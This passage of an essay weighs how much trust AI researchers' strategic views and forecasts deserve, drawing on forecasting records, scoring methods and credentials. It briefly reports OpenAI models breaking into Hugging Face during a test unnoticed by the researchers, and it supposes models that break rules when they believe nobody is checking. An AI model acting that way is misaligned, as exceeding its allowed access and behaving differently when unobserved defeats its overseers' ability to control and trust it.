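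People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. In another study, experimenters included a trick question among ordinary maths problems: if a ship has 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, how old is the captain? About three quarters of the middle-school students gave a number. One boy answered 36 and explained that you add in problems like this. A machine learning researcher might make a similar mistake by asking which policy would minimise the risk, as if governments and companies were parameters in a model, and forgetting that they will react to the policy.

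Ballantyne recommends either learning the other field or giving confident answers only to narrower questions. Experts can also make conditional claims. An interpretability researcher could say that if companies keep training models the same way, current tools will miss certain kinds of deception. The researcher can then leave others to predict what companies will do.

But somebody has to answer the whole question, and no existing field covers all of it. Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests that they never do so alone. If a colleague from another field checks an answer and finds it sensible, the answer becomes more reasonable to believe.

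Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. But they say a trespasser also needs a sense of whose opinions to take very seriously and how cautiously to disagree, which comes from long experience in a field and which trespassers almost always lack. Collins found the same kind of knowledge among physicists, who knew to ignore Weber's paper. An AI researcher new to policy may understand every report on export controls and still not know which ones officials consider worthless.

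### A worked example

Nobody has measured how closely research skill and strategic skill go together, because nobody has a reliable test of strategic skill. The following numbers are therefore based on the assumptions that the correlation between the two is 0.3 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and that both skills follow a bell curve.

Take a researcher who is three standard deviations above the mean at research. Only about one person in 740 is that good. Her expected strategic skill is:

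0.3 × 3 = 0.9 standard deviations above the mean

Her expected score of 0.9 is only an average for researchers like her, whose scores vary around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. To be more than two standard deviations above the population mean at strategy, she would have to beat her expected score by more than (2 − 0.9) ÷ 0.95, or about 1.15, of these smaller standard deviations. The chance of that is about 12 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for people at large.

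| Assumed correlation | Her expected strategic skill | Chance that she exceeds 2 | Chance that she is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 4% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 12% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 28% | 4% |

At 0.3, she is about five times as likely as a random person to be an excellent strategist, but the odds are still about seven to one against it. Nanda calls a research record "weak evidence" in his summary and "moderate evidence" a few paragraphs later, and both could be fair given these numbers.

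A research record is even less useful for choosing between researchers. Suppose another speaker at the same conference is two standard deviations above the mean at research. With a correlation of 0.3, the better researcher has only about a 59 per cent chance of being the better strategist. The real figure could be lower still if the organisers invite people who are excellent at either research or strategy, because a speaker with a mediocre research record is then probably there for their strategic work.

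Research skill and strategic judgment are probably positively correlated. General reasoning ability should help with both, even though practice at one doesn't give practice at the other. Well-known researchers also hear confidential information and talk to important people, which should improve their strategic views regardless of their initial talent for strategy. But more people also try to persuade them of things.

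### Replies to Nanda

Several people who responded to Nanda's essay thought he was wrong about his listeners, or that his advice would make little difference to them.

One reader who works on AI policy agreed that research skill doesn't automatically bring strategic skill, but thought the link depends heavily on the kind of research. Interpretability may be unusually bad training for strategy because its feedback is so good and its work so detailed. People who study the effects of AI on society work with slower and messier evidence, and many social scientists spend their careers thinking about institutions and power. This seems plausible, and it would mean that a single correlation for all researchers is too crude. But people who are used to working without much feedback aren't necessarily good at it, and political scientists may only have had more practice at forming opinions that nobody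 can check.

Another reader argued that people who ask Nanda about strategy aren't confusing research skill with strategic skill. They see him as a member of the AI elite and want to hear what insiders are saying, just as people ask film stars about geopolitics without thinking that acting is good preparation for it. This must be true of some questioners. But the same reader admitted attending one of Nanda's sessions and thinking, roughly, that Nanda had come top in maths at Cambridge and that smart people are right about lots of things. That is very close to the mistake Nanda describes. Even people who come only to hear what insiders are saying may end up believing it.

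A third objection is that lay people have no better source. Even other researchers probably can't tell who is good at strategy, so a lay reader may as well listen to the researchers. Someone else replied that it is more useful to ask how much anyone should change their mind. If a reader decides that every expert deserves less trust than they thought, their ranking of the experts stays the same, but they should change their own view much less. For example, someone who had raised their probability for a claim from 5 to 50 per cent on the word of a famous researcher might raise it only to 15.

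The best of the three objections is that lay people have no better source, and it is compatible with nearly everything Nanda wrote. But it depends on researchers being the only candidates. A reader could also listen to economists on what companies will do and to former officials on what governments will do, and both groups have had some feedback on those questions.

Asking people to defer less may not work either. One reader compared Nanda to the hero of Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, whose followers take his denial that he is the Messiah as proof that he is. A researcher who says that his strategic opinions aren't very reliable sounds humble and sensible, which makes people want to trust those opinions. Nanda agreed and said he found this annoying.

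### How could anyone recognise a good strategist?

The reader who works on AI policy suggested that political influence is better evidence of strategic skill than papers are. Changing what a government does seems to require understanding how the world works. Most of the people this reader considers good strategists have reached senior government posts or shaped policies such as American export controls on chips. The rest had an important idea years before other people saw that it mattered.

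Nanda wasn't convinced. Influence seemed to him a very different skill, since many influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways. The other reader accepted that becoming a politician depends mostly on other things, but thought strategic skill might matter more for a politician's advisers.

Nanda's objection seems stronger. Getting a policy adopted shows that an adviser has influence, but it doesn't show that the policy was a good idea, and the adviser may never find out whether it was. Influence can even make matters worse, as the doctor's unwashed hands did. If an adviser predicts that AI will become a military race and persuades a government to treat it as one, the prediction may come true because of the adviser. People with influence also usually have an agenda, as someone else pointed out in the discussion, so outsiders can't assume that they believe what they say in public.

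Nanda replied that having seen something important early is just an unusually important kind of good forecasting record. Forecasting records are a more promising test than influence, though the most important questions take a long time to resolve.

Nanda admitted that he had no great answer. Apart from good predictions, he looks for people whose picture of the world seems coherent, but he says this gives a lot of false positives. He is most impressed by people who took a position he thought was wrong or even ridiculous, in a field he knows well, and who he later came to think were right. He gives Olah credit for this. It is a good test because it doesn't reward people merely for agreeing with him at the time. But only insiders can use it, because outsiders don't know enough about interpretability to change their minds about it for good reasons.

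Even without expertise, an outsider can at least ask researchers whether they put much effort into strategy. One reader noted that many will openly say they don't. Asking would keep people from building their careers around a view that a researcher had barely thought about.

### Strategists who don't know the technology

Generalists who know nothing about AI can also trespass on questions outside their expertise, so these problems aren't a reason to get strategy from them instead. Ballantyne notes that general rules for good thinking, such as considering both sides or looking for alternative explanations, don't help much without background knowledge, because a person who doesn't know a subject can't think of the alternatives.

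Suppose an experienced government adviser drafts a law that forbids companies to release a model until they have examined its internal computations and proved that it isn't deceiving anyone. The adviser may be right about how to get the law through parliament, how to enforce it and which companies will object, but no existing method can provide that proof. Companies would have to stop releasing models or, more likely, regulators would quietly accept weaker evidence and call it proof. An interpretability researcher with no political sense could have quickly pointed out the problem.

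Many strategic plans include a technical claim like this. The adviser doesn't need to run the experiments, but does need to know which claims to check and whom to ask. That can be hard for an outsider, as Ballantyne acknowledges, because the adviser may pick a researcher whose colleagues disagree. It is safer to ask several researchers whether any current tool can do what the law requires. They will probably also answer if asked whether the law is a good idea, but their research skill may not carry over to that question.

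## Can past forecasts show whose judgement is good?

Someone who correctly predicted the last five years of AI has given better evidence of strategic judgement than someone who published good papers, and anyone can check it now that the five years are over. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can use them because a claim that only experts could assess when it was made can later become one that anyone can check. For example, a novice who can't assess a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe can see whether the eclipse happens. Similarly, people who know nothing about air conditioning can notice that the house is cool after one repairer's visit and was as hot as before after another's.

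Goldman adds that some successes are very unlikely to be luck. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and most of the countless ways to try to land a spacecraft on the moon would have failed. But a question like "Will AI pass this test by December?" has only two answers, so a person who guesses will often be right. Goldman also admits that novices can only occasionally find the records they need. Jurors can't leave the courtroom to look up how often an expert witness has been right, and most AI researchers have never published a dated forecast.

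### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, it takes the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't) and squares it. A forecaster's score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

For example, *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. Compare McLau with an imaginary colleague who had said 5 per cent:

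- McLau: (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36
- the colleague: (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025

Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, so 0.36 is poor. But people who say 60 per cent should be wrong four times in ten, and this may have been one of those times. McLau's forecast can be scored this way because he gave a number. Elon Musk's forecast on the same list said only that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by 2025. It is rated "mostly false", with a note that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate.

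Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster made predictions in five areas, such as mathematics and video. In each area, she named a task she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20 per cent chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks. But even then the chance of exactly four is only 41 per cent, so five results can't show much about her calibration.

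### How many forecasts does it take?

Suppose one forecaster is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and another on 60 per cent. Statisticians often design a test so that it has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where there is none and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one. By that standard, the number of resolved questions each forecaster needs is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

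The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 and 80 per cent standards. The middle term measures how much luck affects the two results. The last term is the square of the gap between the forecasters, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

| Better forecaster | Weaker forecaster | Questions each needs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% right | 60% right | about 30 |
| 80% right | 60% right | about 80 |
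| 70% right | 60% right | about 350 |
| 65% right | 60% right | about 1,470 |

A researcher who makes ten checkable forecasts a year would need 35 years to reach 350. Perhaps half as many would be enough if both people answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. But the formula assumes the questions are independent. Ten forecasts about how well language models will do in exams are closer to one or two independent forecasts, because a single unexpected improvement in training could settle them all.

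Readers can accept a less strict standard. After 20 questions each, the better forecaster will be ahead about 69 per cent of the time, level about 11 per cent and behind about 20 per cent, so choosing whoever is ahead is a good deal better than tossing a coin.

A track record is much less useful when people look at a forecaster only because of a famous success. If 100 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right. Journalists will want to interview that person, and readers are unlikely to hear about the other 99.

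### Copying whoever was right first

Good track records can also do harm when people act on them too soon. The philosopher Alice Huang showed this in *Track Records* with a computer simulation of a scientific community. Each member tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from never to always. In every round, each member tosses the coin once, updates their opinion with varying degrees of error, and predicts the next toss. All members can see how accurate the others' predictions have been.

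In one version, the members learn only from their own tosses. In the other, they also move towards the average opinion of the members with the best records. Deferring to the best records made the community less accurate, even though it let weak members borrow from strong ones. It also greatly weakened the link between a member's accuracy and how much the others relied on that member.

This happened because the best early records were mostly due to luck. Members copied the lucky few, including their mistakes, and soon everyone held nearly the same opinion. Further tosses then couldn't separate good judges from bad ones, because someone who thinks the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time will score about the same as someone who thinks it lands heads 72 per cent of the time.

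Accuracy improved greatly when members ignored one another until each had made 50 tosses, and less when half of them picked at random whom to consult. Huang warns that real research may never produce 50 results. The model is extremely simple, and a similar one by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which people learn slowly whom to consult, gave much more hopeful results.

AI forecasting looks more like the bad case, because important results are rare and a good early one makes a person famous at once. Anyone who then adopts that person's timeline will get the same scores from then on, even if they understand nothing about AI.

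Huang also mentions two ways a record can mislead without any copying. The best scientists may choose the hardest questions and so be wrong more often. Experts may also publicise only their controversial opinions, because nobody is interested in the ones everybody shares.

### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected enough forecasts to avoid most of these problems. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over about two decades they made some 28,000 forecasts, for example on whether a country's government or borders would change. The forecasters did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible or nearly so happened. Specialists were hardly better at forecasting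 events in their own regions than well-informed people from other fields.

Experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their credentials or politics. Tetlock called the less accurate group hedgehogs, because they explained everything with one big idea, and the more accurate group foxes, because they drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Experts whom the media frequently consulted tended to be less accurate. Hedgehogs probably make better guests because definite answers are more interesting than qualified ones.

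Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast world events. After the first year, he and his colleagues picked out about the top 2 per cent and called them superforecasters. Most of them stayed near the top in later years, which luck alone would not explain. So forecasting skill exists, and a record can reveal it when people answer hundreds of questions that resolve within months. But in Tetlock's earlier data, accuracy fell towards chance as the horizon approached five years, and many strategic questions about AI look further ahead than that.

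### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Nobody in AI safety has a record like those. People argue over a few well-known forecasts instead, and the longest argument has been about Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is almost certain to kill everyone. Many readers take this seriously partly because it is his view. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that they should give his estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference.

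Two of Garfinkel's six examples are predictions that have clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI more capable than people some time between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

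The other four depend more on Garfinkel's own judgement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a few programmers with little computing power to find some deep insights and write a program that improved itself and quickly transformed the world. Garfinkel thinks the enormous amounts of computing power and data behind recent AI count against this. Hanson was also wrong in that debate when he praised Cyc, an attempt to write common sense into a computer by hand that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had twice treated an argument for AI risk as stronger than it was and hadn't publicly taken his own mixed record into account.

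Several commenters thought the choice of examples was unfair. One compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly high-school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky had publicly disowned his early opinions. The 2001 forecast also came with a warning that it was "only a guess". This commenter still agreed with Yudkowsky on most of the disputed examples, and so didn't count them as mistakes. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, while more cautious people may look better only because they have predicted so little. (What readers should take from an overconfident but original thinker is a separate question from how well that thinker forecasts.)

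Garfinkel had himself called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller list would make Yudkowsky look better. After the discussion, he also conceded that he had used the first examples that came to mind, hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer, and might leave out the example about coherence arguments, which infer how an AI will behave from a theorem about rational choice. But he stood by the nanotechnology example. Very few 20-year-olds come to believe that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about ten years and then devote years of work to preventing it. Garfinkel thinks this closely resembles Yudkowsky's current predictions about AI and isn't comparable to a school essay.

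He seems right that the early misses count as evidence. Disowning a forecast doesn't remove it from the record, although visibly learning from the mistake makes a repeat less likely. But nobody can work out a success rate from a list of misses, and two failed forecasts from the start of a long career are weak evidence. They do mean that anyone who defers to Yudkowsky because he has an outstanding forecasting record ought to be able to produce that record. Yudkowsky has made this difficult by avoiding forecasts for particular years, because he considers making them a harmful habit.

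### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo's record looks much better. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story of how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checks 35 of its predictions:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
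| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The last row sums the yearly figures; the totals printed in the evaluation are slightly off.) The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024, as one would expect for years further ahead.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called Kokotajlo's predictions "frighteningly accurate". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right, then lists exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors on a later project wrote this review, so its praise is slightly weaker evidence and its list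 of mistakes is stronger evidence.

The 2021 story gave no probabilities for its events, so it has no Brier score. It is also unclear how many of the 35 predictions other well-informed people would have made at the time, and Kokotajlo deserves less credit for those. The problem of the 100 guessers applies here too, since people remember this story mostly because it did well. Still, luck alone is a poor explanation for 19 correct predictions, because specific predictions about a changing technology can be wrong in far more ways than a yes-or-no guess can.

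In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and far surpasses people during 2027. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but that adding detail makes any story less likely to be true, so it is not quite a forecast. If a scenario makes 35 independent claims and each is 80 per cent likely, on average about seven will be wrong, and the chance that all of them come true is about 1 in 2,500.

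Early in 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the measures they could put numbers on had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the other predictions were on schedule. Some of the results were:

| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
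| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on several choices. It is an average across categories of prediction, such as revenue or computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The graders preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Another measure was the length of coding task that AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. Progress on this measure was at 66 per cent of the pace shown on a graph published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error. Compared with the model behind the graph, the pace was 104 per cent.

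The speed-up that AI gives to software research was well behind the scenario's schedule. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up that existed when they wrote the scenario. Part of the error therefore came from overestimating how much AI was already speeding up the research.

These forecasters graded their own work, but they published the calculations and chose a headline figure that was worse for them than the alternatives. The grading doesn't settle whether they are right about what comes next. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, its rapid takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their timelines had grown longer during 2025, but in the AI Futures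 Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader who had adopted his view would have had to move the date later and then earlier within about a year.

Forecasts are easier to score if people agree on the terms beforehand. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* sets out terms for a prediction by the AI company Anthropic. If AI systems obviously can't do any of several things by the start of July 2027, such as automating AI research almost completely, the prediction will have clearly failed. The essay's author expects it to fail. Without such terms, many forecasts stay unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.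 Three were on track and one was clearly wrong, but the other four were still open or too early to grade.

### Scoring the parts of a forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the United States was short of radiologists, and its hospitals were offering a record number of places to train them. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

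Hinton's forecast about radiologists combined a claim about software with a claim about hospitals. Software did become very good at reading some kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, regulators and insurers limit what software may do alone, and doctors can order more scans when each one is quicker to read. Hinton knew more than almost anyone about the software but had no special knowledge of hospitals, which looks like the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein described. He has since become one of the best-known people to warn about the dangers of AI, and critics often cite this forecast against him. It is a fair reason to doubt him on how quickly institutions will adopt AI, but it is much less relevant to whether people could control a system more capable than themselves.

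Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of when AI would transform the world is easier to assess part by part, because she published the calculation behind it. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on company spending and the price of computing power. But she assumed that better algorithms would bring progress of 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Her figure came mainly from one paper about an easy image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. She had said she was least sure of her estimate of algorithmic progress. A reader who scored only the final date would mark her down and miss that she made two good forecasts and warned about the one that proved wrong.

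Sceptics have records too, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has one of the most systematic. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions, with dates, about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. By his own scoring, he has done well on driverless cars. Companies were then promising them within a few years, but they took much longer.

Brooks often predicts that something will happen no earlier than a certain year. Such a forecast stays correct each year the event doesn't happen, and most dramatic changes don't happen in most years, so a fair score has to compare it with what other people expected. Brooks deserves credit for his forecasts about self-driving cars because many informed people publicly disagreed with him and were wrong, but he would deserve very little for predicting that nobody would live on Mars by 2020. His success in forecasting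 machines that have to cope with traffic may also be a poor guide to how well he can predict how quickly software will learn to do research.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

Group forecasting records avoid some of the problems with famous individuals' records, because organisers choose the questions in advance and keep everyone's answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, some for the next few years and some as far ahead as 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

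By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
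| AI's score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the last result, the forecast of 2.3 per cent has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent has a score of 0.84. Both scores are terrible, but the experts' is better.

There are two problems with concluding from these results that the experts should also be trusted more on the danger from AI. First, the four results aren't independent, since they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Second, the experts also expected faster progress on climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups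 greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts' estimate was nearly twice the superforecasters'. So perhaps the experts simply expected technology of every kind to arrive sooner, rather than understanding AI better.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3 per cent of participants. But the individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules.

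Newer forecasts have erred in both directions. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected AI to reach 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the end of the year, but it reached 81. They also expected AI companies to earn about half of what they did. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Anyone who had raised every forecast of AI progress because of the 2022 tournament would have done worse on the coding test and better on revenue.

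The tournament's organisers also checked whether more accurate forecasters held different views on the long-run danger. In 2022 the median superforecaster had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so short-run accuracy gave outsiders no reason to prefer either figure.

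This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because thirty-eight questions are too few to rank people whose accuracy is so similar, and only some of the questions were about AI. If the ranking is mostly noise, it won't correlate with views on extinction, even if good judges do hold distinctive ones. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

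### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Even a noise-free ranking would mainly show who understands how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. But someone can expect the same scores as everyone else and still think human-level AI is far off, because doing well on a benchmark is easier than doing a job. According to the article, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company. They could in principle tie on every benchmark question and still disagree about the timeline.

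Past forecasts are even less useful for judging someone's views on catastrophe. Nadia and Owen might make identical forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether it could escape human control. As another comment on the *AI 2027* grading points out, people can score a prediction about revenue or benchmarks, but nobody can yet measure whether a model is really aligned.

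People learn very little about whose forecast is better by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens, until it is too late. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of one in the next 75 years, Owen thinks there is a 1 per cent chance, and each spreads the risk evenly over the period. Nadia then sees about a 91 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and Owen sees a 99.9 per cent chance. After ten such years, a reader who began by finding them equally credible should lower the chance that Nadia is right from 50 per cent to 48. If Nadia thinks the danger will come mainly after those ten years, as people who worry about more advanced systems often do, the reader should lower it even less.

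Short-run accuracy can still affect how much weight an estimate deserves, if the estimate depends partly on things the person has forecast before. If Nadia is worried partly because she expects AI to do most research by 2032, and she has been right about the pace of progress for five years, a reader should take that part of her argument more seriously. Her record does not similarly support the claim that control will fail. A record of confident errors is relevant to a slightly wider range of claims, because someone who has repeatedly been certain about the near future and wrong is probably overconfident about the distant future too, whether they predict disaster or rule it out.

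Forecasts would be most useful for choosing between Nadia and Owen where their theories of control imply different results. Each could predict how often next year's models will break a rule when given evidence that nobody is checking, and whether a new training method will still prevent this after six months of use. If they can't name any result in the next few years that they would predict differently, scoring their forecasts won't help anyone choose between them.

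## What do credentials and employment show?

Few AI researchers have a forecasting record long enough to score, so most people fall back on degrees, prizes and jobs when deciding whom to believe. Each of these means that somebody once judged the person good at something, though rarely at assessing AI risk.

Examiners award a doctorate in machine learning after reading a thesis on a narrow problem, such as how to train a network on less data, and questioning the candidate about it. They don't ask how likely people are to lose control of AI, and they would have no way to mark the answer. Prize committees set a much higher standard, but they also judge finished work. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research that made deep neural networks practical. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural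 networks he did mostly in the 1980s. By then people could see the methods working on their phones, but they can't check a judgement about AI catastrophe that way.

A job at an AI company shows that managers thought the person could do work such as training or testing models. It also lets the person see things outsiders can't, such as unreleased models. This access may become more valuable. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. But employees miss things too. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the researchers running the test didn't know, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

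Employees are also well placed to report what their colleagues think. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over. In the posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press. Because he worked with these people for three years, his account is good evidence about what they believe, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

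Several researchers have given their own estimates of the risk from AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. The three estimates are not directly comparable because their time frames and conditions differ, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for producing such estimates.

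### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award know as much about neural networks as anyone alive, and they disagree about whether AI could kill everybody.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He recently told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his estimate as about 50 per cent. The two figures differ partly because of the time limit. Hinton also said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, but that he usually said 10 to 20 per cent because people he respected thought the risk was lower.

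Bengio is worried too, and in 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20 per cent. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that answers questions without having goals of its own. LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. He has argued for years that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build later systems with safe objectives. In his view, people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, and a machine could be very intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

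Prizes can't settle the disagreement over AI risk between Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, because all three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep neural networks. Hinton's later Nobel doesn't break the tie, since it was for more of the same work. Counting Hinton and Bengio against LeCun would make the answer depend on how many people happened to share the award.

Their expertise bears on parts of the argument. Whether language models can become much more capable is partly a technical question, and LeCun's opinion on it deserves real weight. But he also expects other methods to reach human-level intelligence eventually, so if he is right about the limits of language models, that would mostly delay the danger. His near-zero estimate of the risk depends on the claim that people will design those later systems safely, which the Turing Award committee wasn't assessing.

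The split does show that some common dismissals are wrong. Hinton and Bengio are counterexamples to the claim that only people ignorant of AI fear it, and LeCun is an equally good counterexample to the claim that everyone who understands AI is afraid.

### Do AI researchers know the safety arguments?

Most AI researchers have won no prizes, and the arguments about catastrophe may never have come up in their work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed about 1,090 people in machine learning, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 replies. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were safety researchers. One accepted paper or a year's experience was enough to be included.

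Participants rated how well they knew several terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, which underlies Nadia's argument about the off switch. Only 21 per cent said they knew the term well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Fifty-eight per cent had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

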